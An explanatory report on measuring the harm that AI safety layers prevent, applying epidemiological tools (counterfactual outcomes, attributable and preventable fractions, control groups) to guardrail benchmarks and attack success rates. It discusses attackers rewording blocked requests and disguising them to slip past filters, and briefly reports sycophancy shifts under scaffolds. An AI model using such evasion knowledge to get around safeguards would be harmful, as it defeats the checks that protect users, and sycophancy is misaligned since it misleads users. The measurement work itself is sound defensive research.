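# Measuring how much harm an AI safety layer prevents

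## What a safety layer does and what counts as harm prevented

A safety layer, or guardrail, is a component that a developer adds around an AI model to stop harmful requests or outputs. Most safety layers are classifiers, smaller models that label text as safe or unsafe. The harm a layer prevents is the difference between the harm that occurs with it in place and the harm that would have occurred without it, given the same requests or users and everything else unchanged. Nobody running a live service can directly observe the second quantity, called the unguarded counterfactual, and many published figures about guardrails measure something easier.

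Medicine has the same difficulty with drugs and vaccines, because researchers cannot observe how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. Epidemiologists and trial statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, and many of their methods also apply to AI systems.

### Kinds of safety layer

An input filter reads the user's request before the main model does and can block it. An output filter reads the model's answer before it reaches the user. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing company Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with NVIDIA, explains why some products use both. Innocent-looking requests sometimes produce harmful answers, and an input filter is unlikely to catch those requests.

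Other layers send a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5. When a classifier detects a restricted biology task, Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, answers instead. The switch can happen before the answer starts or partway through it, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Routing makes prevented harm harder to measure because the person still gets an answer. An evaluator has to judge both what the weaker model wrote and any text the stronger model delivered before the switch.

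Agents are models that take actions such as running commands or editing files, so they need a safety layer that reviews those actions. *SkillHarm* (2026) tested a guardrail that received the user's task, the agent's instruction files and everything the agent had done so far, and decided at each step whether to allow the next action.

All of these are separate from the model's own refusals. Developers train models to decline harmful requests or to answer them only at a safe level of detail. OpenAI's *GPT-5* describes one such method, safe-completions, which trains for the safety of the answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict on the user's intent. This trained behaviour remains when a developer removes the layer, so the harm it prevents should not be credited to the layer.

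### Two outcomes for every request

Statisticians describe the problem in terms of potential outcomes. Each request for harmful help has two, one with the layer on and one with it off. The layer prevents a harmful answer when it stops harmful help that the model would otherwise have given. If the model would have refused anyway, the block makes no difference to safety. On a live service, the layer is either on or off when the request arrives, so only one of the two outcomes happens.

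Comparing groups gets around this problem. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) illustrate the reasoning in *Comparison requires valid measurement* with a hypothetical drug trial. After three years, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive, compared with 40% of those on standard care. Each figure describes only the patients in the trial, but the researchers want to use it to estimate how the whole patient population would fare under that treatment. For a guardrail, the control arm is a group of requests or users without the layer, and researchers can use its results to estimate how much harm would occur without it.

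This report uses four terms from that tradition. Risk is the share of a group in which an event occurs, here the share of harmful attempts that end in a harmful answer. Randomisation means assigning the layer to requests or users by chance, so that the groups with and without it otherwise differ only by luck. Confounding is a difference between the guarded and unguarded groups, other than the layer, that also affects harm. For example, a company might filter only its free accounts, and those accounts might attract more abuse. A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%.

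### An invented chat service

Suppose a chat service gets 1,000,000 requests a week, of which 1,000 seek harmful help. Without a safety layer the model refuses 600 of those and gives 400 harmful answers. The operator then adds an input filter, which flags 850 of the 1,000 harmful attempts. The filter also flags 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 0.5% of them. The harmful attempts divide like this:

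| | Model alone would refuse | Model alone would give a harmful answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer flags | 510 | 340 | 850 |
| Layer lets through | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The layer prevents 340 harmful answers a week, and 60 remain. The operator's dashboard shows 5,845 blocks (850 plus 4,995), but only about 6% of them prevented a harmful answer.

The operator cannot get the 340 from the service's logs alone. The logs record the 5,845 blocks, and with some labelling the operator can find out that 850 of them were harmful attempts and that 60 harmful answers got through. How the 850 divide into 510 and 340 depends on what the model would have done with requests it never received. An output filter is easier to assess because the model has already written the answer that the filter withholds, and somebody can read it.

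Block counts also change for reasons mostly unrelated to harm. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, including many that were very likely benign. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier and, in its own testing, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. It also checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. If that check was accurate, blocks fell steeply but the harm prevented hardly changed.

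Recall, the share of harmful attempts that the layer flags, can differ from the share of harmful answers it prevents. Both are 85% in this example (850 of 1,000 attempts and 340 of 400 answers), but only because the example assumes that the filter does equally well on requests the model would refuse and requests it would answer. With the same 85% recall, the layer would prevent only 250 harmful answers if the model answered all 150 missed attempts, and all 400 if the model refused them all.

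The F1 score shares this weakness, and it also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless requests. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. On the live service, precision is 850 out of 5,845, about 15%, and F1 is 0.25. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the same filter with the same error rates would have an F1 of 0.92, because it would have fewer harmless requests to flag by mistake for each harmful one.

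### The same blocks in front of different models

Real data show how much detection and prevention can differ. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran 1,100 harmful medical queries through five models, with and without input filters. One of the filters, OpenAI's moderation service, blocked 506 of the queries. An input filter reads only the query, so it blocked the same 506 for every model. The last column below converts the percentages into approximate numbers of answers.

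| Model behind the filter | Unsafe answers without filter | Unsafe answers with filter | Unsafe answers prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0 |
| Med-V1-L3B | 11.0% | 9.9% | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7% | 18.5% | 24 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 38.9% | 22.9% | 176 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 34.0% | 306 |

Part of the explanation is that a filter cannot prevent many unsafe answers from a model that gives few. But the filter also removed a smaller share of the unsafe answers from some models. It removed about 45% of OpenBioLLM's, in line with its recall of 46%, but only about a tenth of those from Qwen2.5 and Med-V1. This is probably because the filter and the models' own training catch the same blatant queries, and both miss the indirect or clinically phrased ones. The 85% in both columns for the invented service is therefore somewhat optimistic.

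A language model judged the answers. It agreed with human annotators 91% of the time in a check on 200 queries, so the small differences in the upper rows are less reliable than the large ones in the lower rows. The results for a second filter, Llama Guard, show the same pattern and don't depend on small differences. Llama Guard blocked 1,085 of the 1,100 queries, which prevented roughly 17 unsafe answers from Llama-3.1 and roughly 680 from OpenBioLLM.

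Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, report a test in which a text filter blocked all 100 harmful prompts, although the unguarded model had given a harmful answer to only 3. In the same paper, the system returns a fixed refusal text when the filter blocks a prompt, so an evaluator can easily count the filter's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. When the filter read disguised requests exactly as the attacker sent them, it produced 41% to 45% of the refusals and the model produced the rest.

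As Zhang and colleagues say, that share divides up the refusals a system emits and doesn't measure prevention. In the same tests, the filter blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 prompts, and successful attacks fell by 9 to 20 per 100 compared with no filter. Somewhere between a third and two thirds of the blocks therefore stopped an attack that would otherwise have succeeded.

### Attack success rate and guardrail pass rate

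The attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts that end in a harmful answer from the whole system, model and layer together. The guardrail pass rate is the share of harmful attempts that the layer lets through, whatever the model then does with them. On the invented service, the attack success rate is 6% (60 of 1,000) and the pass rate is 15% (150 of 1,000). The rates differ because the model refused 90 of the attempts that the layer let through.

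*HE-Guardrail* (2026), which follows an existing framework for scoring guardrails on security, efficiency and utility, reports both rates and has a convenient notation for them. For each attempt, let *a* be 1 if the guardrail accepts it and 0 if it blocks it. Let *h* be 1 if the model's response is harmful and 0 otherwise. If *h* stands for what the model would write were the attempt let through, then, averaging over all attempts:

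- guardrail pass rate = mean of *a*
- attack success rate with the layer = mean of *a* × *h*
- attack success rate without the layer = mean of *h*
- share of attempts where the layer prevents a harmful answer = mean of (1 − *a*) × *h*

The last line is the third minus the second (40% minus 6%), which gives 34 harmful answers prevented per 100 attempts. Calculating it requires the value of *h* for blocked attempts, which an input filter hides.

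*HE-Guardrail* warns that a low attack success rate alone does not necessarily mean the guardrail is effective, since the model may be doing the refusing. In the medical test, Llama-3.1 had an unsafe-answer rate of 1.6% with no guardrail. A low pass rate is no more reliable as a measure. Llama Guard let through 1.4% of the medical queries, but it had almost no harm to prevent when placed in front of Llama-3.1.

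*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for embodied agents, which are AI systems that act in a physical or simulated environment. Its bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes, and its hazard success rate is the share in which the environment ends up in the harmful state the attacker wanted. The hazard success rate is typically lower, because an agent that receives a malicious instruction may still fail to carry it out.

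For agents, recall can also be made more informative by counting only the attacks that succeeded, as *SkillHarm* does in its miss rate. One reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Terra, missed 4% of these attacks in one setting and 12% in another. If a block ends the attack before any damage is done, the remaining 96% and 88% estimate the share of successful attacks that the layer would have prevented. The reviewer also blocked 42% and 40% of the runs in which no attack succeeded, which is a serious drawback. For the chat service, the matching figure is 340 out of 400, which excludes the 600 attempts that the model refuses.

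Subtracting one attack success rate from another makes sense only if both measure the same thing. Chouldechova and colleagues treat each rate as an estimate that depends on which attacks the testers sampled, what they counted as success and how reliable their judge was. If the rate with the layer and the rate without it come from different sets of attacks, we can learn very little about the layer from the difference.

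### What guardrail leaderboards score

Leaderboards for guardrail models mostly score detection. Artificial Analysis ranks classifiers by average F1 across three public datasets and also reports recall, latency and the share of safe content each allows. Every classifier labelled the same 7,232 prompts but no assistant responses, so the scores don't depend on what a model would have answered. About 7% of the prompts in the largest dataset are toxic, while harmful attempts make up 0.1% of traffic on the invented service. At 7%, the invented filter would have an F1 of 0.89.

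Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, rank 14 classifiers by recall on 79,331 samples, again prompts only. Qwen Guard ranks first with a recall of 84%, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard ranks second to last with 25%. Qwen Guard's position depends on its middle label, "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues count as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen Guard would have ranked tenth, with a recall of 47%. It is also unclear what "unsafe" means here, because nearly three quarters of the unsafe samples got that label from an automated toxicity score, and a toxic sentence is often not a request for harmful help.

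Developers use the same measure for their own products. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an F1 for its larger guard model of 82.9% on one labelled moderation set and 79.3% on another. Such scores are useful for choosing between classifiers. To estimate harm prevented from one of these scores, an evaluator also needs at least the unguarded model's answers to the prompts that the classifier flags.

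FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead scores whole systems by the estimated cost of defeating them. This is closer to what an attacker experiences, but the score combines the effects of trained refusals and added filters.

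## Choosing the number to report

An operator could truthfully say that the hypothetical filter prevents 85% of harmful answers, lowers the attack success rate by 34 percentage points, or prevents one harmful answer per roughly 2,900 requests. All three statements describe the same 340 answers a week, but they are useful for different decisions. The choice is harder when the layer covers only part of the traffic, causes some harm itself, or works much better on some attacks than on others.

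### Absolute and relative reductions

The absolute reduction is the risk without the layer minus the risk with it. The relative reduction is that difference divided by the risk without the layer. In the table below, *r*₀ is the attack success rate without the layer (40% on the invented service), and *r*₁ is the rate with it (6%). The last column shows the same filter used with a safer model, which refuses 980 of the 1,000 harmful attempts by itself. For simplicity, the filter still stops 85% of the harmful answers this model would give.

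| Measure | Formula | Invented service | Same filter, safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers a week without the layer | | 400 | 20 |
| Harmful answers a week with the layer | | 60 | 3 |
| Absolute reduction per attempt | *r*₀ − *r*₁ | 34 points | 1.7 points |
| Absolute reduction per million requests | | 340 answers | 17 answers |
| Relative reduction | (*r*₀ − *r*₁) / *r*₀ | 85% | 85% |
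| Number needed to treat | 1 / (*r*₀ − *r*₁) | about 3 attempts | about 59 attempts |
| Blocks per harmful answer averted | blocks / answers prevented | about 17 | about 344 |

The relative reduction is the same in both columns, although the filter prevents twenty times as many harmful answers in one as in the other. The division removes the base rate (here, the risk without the layer), so a report that gives a relative reduction should also give the base rate. Webster (2022), in *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI*, similarly argues that the share of disease cases a risk factor accounts for is important only if the disease is common enough.

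Relative reductions are still the natural choice for comparing filters across services, because they don't depend on how many people attempt misuse. Operators deciding whether a filter is worth running need the absolute reduction per million requests, because they have to screen every request, harmful or not. The absolute reduction per attempt is more useful for judging how much the layer hinders an attacker.

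Doctors often report the number needed to treat, which is 1 divided by the absolute reduction. It is the average number of patients who have to take a treatment for one of them to avoid the bad outcome. For the filter, it is the number of harmful attempts the filter has to cover to prevent one harmful answer, about 3. The number rises to about 2,900 if we count requests of all kinds instead of only harmful attempts.

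Blocks per harmful answer averted is the measure to use when setting the filter's threshold, because it includes the burden on users. Of the roughly 17 blocks for each harmful answer averted, about 15 stop harmless requests and one or two stop harmful attempts that the model would have refused. This average can make a stricter threshold look better than it is. Suppose a stricter setting adds 5,000 blocks a week and averts 20 more harmful answers. The average rises from 17 to about 30 blocks per answer averted, but each of the additional 20 requires 250 blocks.

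### The attributable fraction and vaccine efficacy

Epidemiologists who study harmful exposures such as smoking usually report an attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not have occurred without the exposure. *Attributable fraction and related measures* (Suzuki and Yamamoto, 2023) defines it among exposed people as their actual risk minus the risk they would have had without the exposure, all divided by their actual risk.

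A safety layer fits this definition if "having no layer" counts as the exposure. The exposed attempts are then the unguarded ones, and their risk is *r*₀. Removing the exposure means giving them the layer, which brings their risk down to *r*₁. The attributable fraction is therefore:

(*r*₀ − *r*₁) / *r*₀ = 1 − *r*₁/*r*₀ = 1 − 6/40 = 85%

This is the relative reduction again. Textbooks often write it as (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, the exposed risk divided by the unexposed risk. Here RR is 40/6, or 6.67, which gives 85%.

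Treating the layer itself as the exposure would give (6 − 40)/6, or −567%. Webster warns that such negative fractions have no lower limit and become meaningless when they are large. He recommends coding the state that raises the risk as the exposure, for example not taking a medicine that lowers blood pressure.

Vaccine efficacy is the historical model for this measure. Major Greenwood and Udny Yule introduced it in 1915 for cholera and typhoid vaccines. It uses the same formula, one minus the ratio of the risk among vaccinated people to the risk among unvaccinated people. Sources disagree about what the formula measures. Suzuki and Yamamoto point out that one standard textbook compares a population where everyone is vaccinated with one where nobody is, while a standard dictionary refers only to the placebo group and how many of its members the vaccine would have kept well.

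In an ideal randomised trial, both definitions give the same number because the groups are alike. The numbers can differ when an operator chooses which traffic to filter. If only free accounts have the filter, its effect on them may be larger or smaller than the effect it would have on paying customers, and evaluators should state which effect they are reporting.

### When the layer covers only part of the traffic

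Suppose that 10% of the harmful attempts on the invented service arrive through an older interface that bypasses the filter, and that these attempts are otherwise like the rest. Each week, the 900 guarded attempts produce 54 harmful answers (6%) and the 100 unguarded ones produce 40 (40%), for a total of 94.

- How much has the layer achieved? Without it there would be 400 harmful answers, so it has removed 306 of 400, or 76.5%. This is the prevented fraction.
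- How much more could it achieve? With full coverage 60 harmful answers would remain, so extending it would remove 34 of the current 94, or 36%. This is the preventable fraction.

The prevented fraction is a share of the harm that would occur with no layer anywhere, which nobody observes, while the preventable fraction is a share of the harm that still occurs, which an operator can at least try to count. *Counterfactual-Based Prevented and Preventable Proportions* (Yamada and Kuroki, 2017) gives an example from a textbook in which 40% of a population is immunised by vaccination, and 2% of immunised people and 10% of the others catch a disease. The programme has prevented 32% of the cases that would have occurred without it, and full coverage would prevent 71% of those that remain. A health department could correctly cite the first figure to defend its budget, or the second, which is more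 than twice as large, to ask for a bigger one.

When a filter has high coverage, many of the remaining harmful answers will come through it, even if it works very well. With 90% coverage, more than half of them (54 of 94) do. The same pattern led people in Texarkana to conclude that the measles vaccine didn't work when some vaccinated children caught the disease during a 1970 epidemic, although investigators put the vaccine's efficacy at 95.9%.

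Epidemiologists have a quick method for this situation, known as the screening technique, which needs only two numbers. If *c* is the share of attempts that the layer covers and *s* is the share of harmful answers that come from covered attempts, then:

relative reduction = (*c* − *s*) / (*c* × (1 − *s*))

With *c* at 90% and *s* at 57.4%, the result is 85%, as it should be. An operator could use this calculation without knowing the total number of attempts, but would still need a labeled sample of them to estimate *c*. Its accuracy also depends on guarded and unguarded attempts being alike.

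### The Levin and Miettinen formulas

Two older formulas give the share of current harm due to missing coverage. Let *p* be the share of attempts that have no layer (10%) and *q* the share of harmful answers that come from those attempts (40 of 94, or 42.6%). RR is again 6.67.

- Levin's formula, from 1953: *p*(RR − 1) / (*p*(RR − 1) + 1) = 36%
- Miettinen's formula, from 1974: *q*(RR − 1) / RR = 36%

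The two are algebraically identical when RR is the plain ratio of observed risks. Suzuki and Yamamoto prove that both are correct if and only if the exposed and unexposed groups would have had the same risk without the exposure. For the filter, the condition is that attempts on the older interface would have succeeded 6% of the time if the filter had covered them. The prevented fraction also has a shortcut, coverage times relative reduction (0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5%). This shortcut assumes instead that the guarded attempts would have succeeded 40% of the time without the filter, which can be true when the first assumption is false, and vice versa.

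The errors can be large. Suppose the attackers on the older interface are more skilled, and succeed 60% of the time there but would succeed 20% of the time against the filter. There are now 114 harmful answers a week (54 plus 60), and full coverage would remove 40 of them, or 35%. But the observed risk ratio is 10 (60% divided by 6%), so both formulas give 47%.

An evaluator who knows about the difference in skill might adjust the risk ratio to 60/20, or 3. Miettinen's formula then gives the right answer, 35%, but Levin's gives 17%. Suzuki and Yamamoto say that putting an adjusted ratio into Levin's formula may be the most common mistake in this kind of calculation. People probably make it because *p* is usually easier to find than *q*. In one of their examples, on overweight and mortality, smoking distorts the comparison so much that the unadjusted formulas give about −11% when the true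 fraction is about 7%.

A correct calculation does not settle which change the operator would make. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that the share of disease a population could avoid has a clear meaning only for a specific intervention. Persuading people to eat differently and giving them liposuction would both reduce obesity but would affect deaths differently. Similarly, sending the older interface's traffic through the filter might well remove the 34 harmful answers. Closing the interface might remove all 40, or it might drive its users to the main service, where some would still get harmful answers. Levine also notes that the fractions for separate causes can add up to more than 100%, which is a problem when dividing credit among several layers.

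Suzuki and Yamamoto point out that the definitions of the prevented fraction and the preventable fraction don't include time. The first is therefore not necessarily a statement about the past, or the second a forecast. Using the preventable fraction as a forecast is right only if the risks stay as they are, and attackers who notice that an unfiltered route has closed may well change what they do.

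### Delayed harm and provoked harm

All of these measures describe net changes in the number of harmful events. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) showed that the net change can differ greatly from the number of events in which the exposure played a part. They imagine a group of soldiers exposed to radiation in a weapons test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia. Without the exposure, 18 would have, so the excess is 6 cases, a quarter of the 24.

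This result has at least two possible explanations. The radiation might have caused 6 leukaemias and had nothing to do with the other 18. Or it might have brought every case forward by five years, harming all 24 people, 6 of whom would otherwise have fallen ill after the study ended. A perfect comparison group would give 18 expected cases under either explanation, so more data of the same kind can't show which is correct. Greenland and Robins call the share of cases that are excess the excess fraction, and the share in which the exposure played a part the etiologic fraction. The excess fraction is 25% under both explanations, but the etiologic fraction is 25% under the first and 100% under the second.

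Greenland and Robins note that preventive factors have the same problem, which seems especially relevant to filters because attackers can try again. Suppose the filter blocks somebody on Monday, and a reworded request succeeds on Tuesday. The filter prevented a harmful answer on Monday if the evaluator counts requests, but it prevented nothing if the evaluator counts people who obtained harmful help by the end of the week. Which count is better depends on how it will be used. When timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring time itself, for example as years of life lost. A guardrail evaluation could similarly report how long attackers took to get their first harmful answer. A day's delay may be useful if the operator uses it to suspend the account.

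A layer can also cause harm. If it sends flagged requests to a weaker model, that model may give a harmful answer to a request that the stronger one would have refused. An input filter that only blocks requests can't do this, but a block might lead the user to reword the request and get a fuller answer than the original would have gotten.

Yamada and Kuroki divide cases into four types, which for a layer are as follows:

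| Outcome without the layer | Outcome with the layer | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | Doomed |
| Harmful | Not harmful | Preventive |
| Not harmful | Harmful | Causative |
| Not harmful | Not harmful | Immune |

A different layer could produce the same totals as the invented filter, 400 harmful answers without it and 60 with it. If it provoked none of the 60, it prevented 340. If it provoked 10, it prevented 350. If it provoked all 60, it prevented all 400 of the original ones. From the totals alone, the true prevented share could be anywhere from 85% to 100%. Yamada and Kuroki derive general limits of this kind and show that the usual fraction equals the true share when the protective factor never causes a case.

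The net figure of 340 is normally enough to decide whether to keep the layer. Someone trying to improve the layer would want to know about the answers it provoked, because 60 harmful answers that it caused need a different fix from 60 that it failed to stop. The two kinds of answers may also give harmful help to different people.

### Effect modification and the mix of attacks

A filter rarely works equally well in every setting. Epidemiologists call a factor an effect modifier when the size of an effect varies with it. Medical tests by Li and colleagues showed that the model behind the filter is an effect modifier, and the type of attack is probably just as important.

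Gonçalves and Suzuki (2026) show in *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* that the overall fraction is an average of the groups' fractions, weighted by each group's share of the cases, not its share of the population. They illustrate this with a hypothetical trial in which half the people in each of three groups receive a preventive treatment.

| Group | Share of participants | Risk untreated | Risk treated | Preventable fraction | Share of cases (weight) |
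|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 50% | 50% | 30% | 25% | 66% |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Lowest risk | 20% | 16% | 12% | 14% | 9% |

The overall preventable fraction is 23%. This is close to the highest-risk group's 25% because that group makes up half the participants but two thirds of the cases. The lowest-risk group has almost no effect on the total. The overall figure does not show that the fraction is 14% for a fifth of the participants. Gonçalves and Suzuki recommend reporting each group's fraction and weight alongside the total.

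The relative reduction behaves the same way, except that the weights are shares of the harm that would occur without any layer, as Suzuki and Yamamoto show. Suppose the harmful attempts on the invented service are either crude or skilled. Crude attempts ask directly or use well-known tricks, and skilled ones use disguises designed to get past filters.

| Type of attempt | Harmful answers without the layer | Harmful answers with the layer | Relative reduction | Share of unguarded harm |
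|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 320 | 12 | 96% | 80% |
| Skilled | 80 | 48 | 40% | 20% |
| All | 400 | 60 | 85% | 100% |

The 85% mostly reflects how well the filter stops crude attempts, because they cause 80% of the unguarded harm. The same filter would have a relative reduction of 68% if crude and skilled attempts caused equal amounts of unguarded harm, and 51% if skilled attempts caused 80% of it. The mix of attacks an evaluator puts in a test set therefore partly determines the headline figure, and a service with more determined attackers should expect a lower one.

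Skilled attempts also cause 48 of the 60 harmful answers that remain, so blocking every crude attempt would prevent only 12 more a week. If successful skilled attempts tend to do more damage than successful crude ones, which seems likely for some kinds of misuse, counting harmful answers overstates the share of damage that the filter prevents.

Greenland and Robins give an extreme medical example of this dependence. The gene for phenylketonuria can cause severe intellectual disability, but only in people whose diet contains enough of the amino acid phenylalanine. In a population that eats very little of it, the fraction of cases attributable to the gene is close to zero. They conclude that such measures describe particular populations under particular conditions and are not biological constants. An 85% reduction likewise depends on the filter, the model and the mix of attacks, so a report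 that gives the figure should also describe all three.

### Risk differences and equivalence tests in a safety study

AI safety studies can report these measures without much difficulty. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether scaffolds, software that runs a model through several steps, change how safely the model behaves on benchmarks. Scaffolds are not safety layers, but the comparison has the same form as a test of one, since the same models answer largely the same questions with and without an added component. The main study covered six models, four benchmarks and 60,112 scored responses. It compared questioning the model directly with using each of three scaffolds: ReAct, which alternates reasoning and tool use; a multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer; and map-reduce, which splits a question into parts and combines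 the results.

| Condition | Safe responses | Risk difference (95% confidence interval) | Number needed to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | | |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points (−1.2 to −0.2) | 133 |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points (−1.5 to −0.2) | 119 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points (−8.1 to −6.4) | 14 |

The risk difference is another name for the absolute reduction. The number needed to harm, the counterpart of the number needed to treat, is here the average number of queries it takes to produce one more unsafe response than direct questions would. It becomes unstable when the risk difference is close to zero. For example, the interval for ReAct runs from one additional unsafe response in 83 queries to one in 500, while the interval for map-reduce runs from one in 12 to one in 16.

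Gringras also reports odds ratios, which the study's regression model produces directly. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Under map-reduce the odds of a safe response fell by 36%, but the share of safe responses fell by only about a tenth. Readers can easily mistake a change in odds for a change in risk, but the two are close only for rare events. The invented filter reduces the odds of a harmful answer by 90% and the risk by 85%.

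The averages hide large differences in effect between models and between benchmarks. One benchmark measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user has expressed. Under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose by 0.4 points across all models, but it fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. The number needed to harm of 14 likewise applies only to this mix of benchmarks, each of which has its own definition of a safe response. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the number needed to harm was 5.

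Some of the map-reduce result may be unrelated to safety, because the scaffold usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions when it split them up. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching the same questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks, though the two formats also needed different scoring methods.

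The equivalence test is probably the most useful method the study takes from clinical trials. An ordinary significance test checks whether a difference is zero, and failing to detect one may only mean that the study was too small. An equivalence test checks whether the difference is small enough to ignore. Before collecting the data, Gringras set the limit at 2 points in either direction, and counted a scaffold as equivalent to direct questions if the 90% confidence interval fell entirely within that limit. ReAct (−1.19 to −0.30) and the multi-agent scaffold (−1.37 to −0.28) both passed. Their effects were statistically significant but too small to matter by the study's own standard.

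An operator could use the same test before replacing a filter with a cheaper one, but would need a different limit. A 2-point change is modest when about a quarter of responses are already unsafe. On the invented service, where 6% of harmful attempts succeed, a 2-point limit could allow a filter that lets 8% succeed, which would raise the number of harmful answers from 60 to 80 a week. A half-point limit would hold the increase to 5 a week, but the operator would need many more test attempts to show that the new filter met it.

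## Choosing what to compare the guarded system with

The reductions calculated so far all compare a model that has a filter with the same model without one. An evaluator could instead compare the guarded system with a rival's filter, a version of the model that never refuses, or what people can do without AI. The same filter would get a different score in each comparison.

Drug regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States share long-standing guidance on this choice. ICH's *Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2000), usually called E10, sorts control groups into five types. The last column of the table below gives the nearest equivalent of each type for a safety layer.

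| Control group in a drug trial | Question it answers | Equivalent for a safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo, a dummy that looks like the treatment | How much does the active ingredient do? | A sham layer that adds the same delay or blocks requests at random |
| No treatment | How much difference does the treatment make in total, including people's reactions to getting it? | The same model with the layer off |
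| A different dose | Does a larger dose do more? | The same layer at a stricter or looser threshold |
| An active treatment | Is the new treatment better than an existing one, or about as good? | A rival safeguard or the previous version of the layer, tested on the same requests |
| External, including historical | How do these patients compare with patients outside the trial? | Last quarter's logs, or another service's published figures |

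In the first four types, researchers draw both groups from the same population and follow them over the same period, usually after assigning people at random. External controls lack these protections, and ICH would restrict them to treatments with dramatic effects on diseases with a highly predictable course. Attackers are seldom that predictable, so claims based on comparing a system before and after a safeguard was added need particular care.

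Three other comparisons are common in AI safety but don't fit neatly into this list, because they change or remove the model as well as the layer. They compare the guarded system with a model trained without refusals, another model the user could use instead, or no AI at all.

### One result, seven effects

Suppose 12% of the people who attempt a harmful task succeed with a guarded model's help. All the figures in this table are invented.

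| Comparison group | Success rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained without refusals, no layer | 45% | 33 points | 73% |
| Same model, layer off | 30% | 18 points | 60% |
| Same model, sham layer | 28% | 16 points | 57% |
| Another model that anyone can download | 22% | 10 points | 45% |
| Same model, previous version of the layer | 18% | 6 points | 33% |
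| Same model, rival safeguard | 15% | 3 points | 20% |
| No AI | 10% | −2 points | −20% |

A developer who chose the comparison after seeing these results could pick the one that gave the result they wanted. ICH recommends selecting an external control group before making any comparison, and the same precaution makes sense for all seven rows.

### The same model with the layer off

Comparing the guarded system with the same model without the layer measures what the layer adds to the model's trained refusals. The closest design in medicine is an add-on study, in which every patient gets the standard treatment and only some also get the new one. This comparison is the natural choice for an operator deciding whether to install or keep a layer, because the operator could run the model without it.

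For example, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) tested MAS-Guard, a guardrail that checks what AI agents read, which tools they call and what they send to each other. They used six benchmarks, with three models acting as the agents. In the no-guardrail arm, the models kept their native safety behaviour. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded 27.1% of the time in that arm and 4.8% of the time with MAS-Guard, a relative reduction of 82%. The reductions for the other two models were 86% (Muse-Glimmer-30B) and 71.5% (Grok-4.3).

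Keeping the native behaviour greatly affects some results. The OmniLeak benchmark measures how much private data a group of agents exposes under attack. Grok-4.3's exposure score fell from 16.3% to 0.1% with MAS-Guard. GPT-5.6 Terra's score was already 0.1% with no guardrail, so the comparison shows almost no benefit from MAS-Guard there, although it may be just as good at stopping the attacks. This is the main way that the layer-off comparison can mislead. It correctly measures the layer's effect for the present model and present attacks, but it can't show how much protection the layer would provide if somebody got around the model's own refusals.

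The overall figures also depend on what counts as a successful attack. In the OverThink benchmark, an attack succeeds if it makes the agent do at least twice as much reasoning as usual, which wastes money but is a mild harm compared with a data leak. OverThink accounts for about 45% of the successful attacks on the unguarded GPT-5.6 Terra, and MAS-Guard stopped all of them. On the other five benchmarks combined, the success rate fell from about 23% to 7.5%, a 68% reduction, compared with 82% when OverThink is included. Kachuee and colleagues warn against reading their rates as a severity-weighted or absolute measure of real-world harm.

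Another weakness of a no-treatment control is that everyone can tell who got the treatment. ICH suggests having somebody who doesn't know the assignments judge the outcomes. In a guardrail test, the person or model scoring the answers that got through shouldn't be told which arm they came from.

### Models trained without refusals

A helpful-only model is a version of the model that follows instructions but hasn't had the usual training to refuse harmful ones. Comparing it with the complete guarded system measures the combined effect of the safety layer and the refusal training.

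Suppose a helpful-only version of the model on the invented chat service would give harmful answers to all 1,000 harmful attempts a week. The filter would still stop 850 of them.

| | Harmful answers without the filter | Harmful answers with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 1,000 | 150 |
| Model with trained refusals | 400 | 60 |

Cutting harmful answers from 1,000 to 60 is a 94% reduction, but refusal training alone would prevent 600 of those 940 answers. The filter adds the other 340, so an operator who credited it with all 940 would overstate its effect almost threefold.

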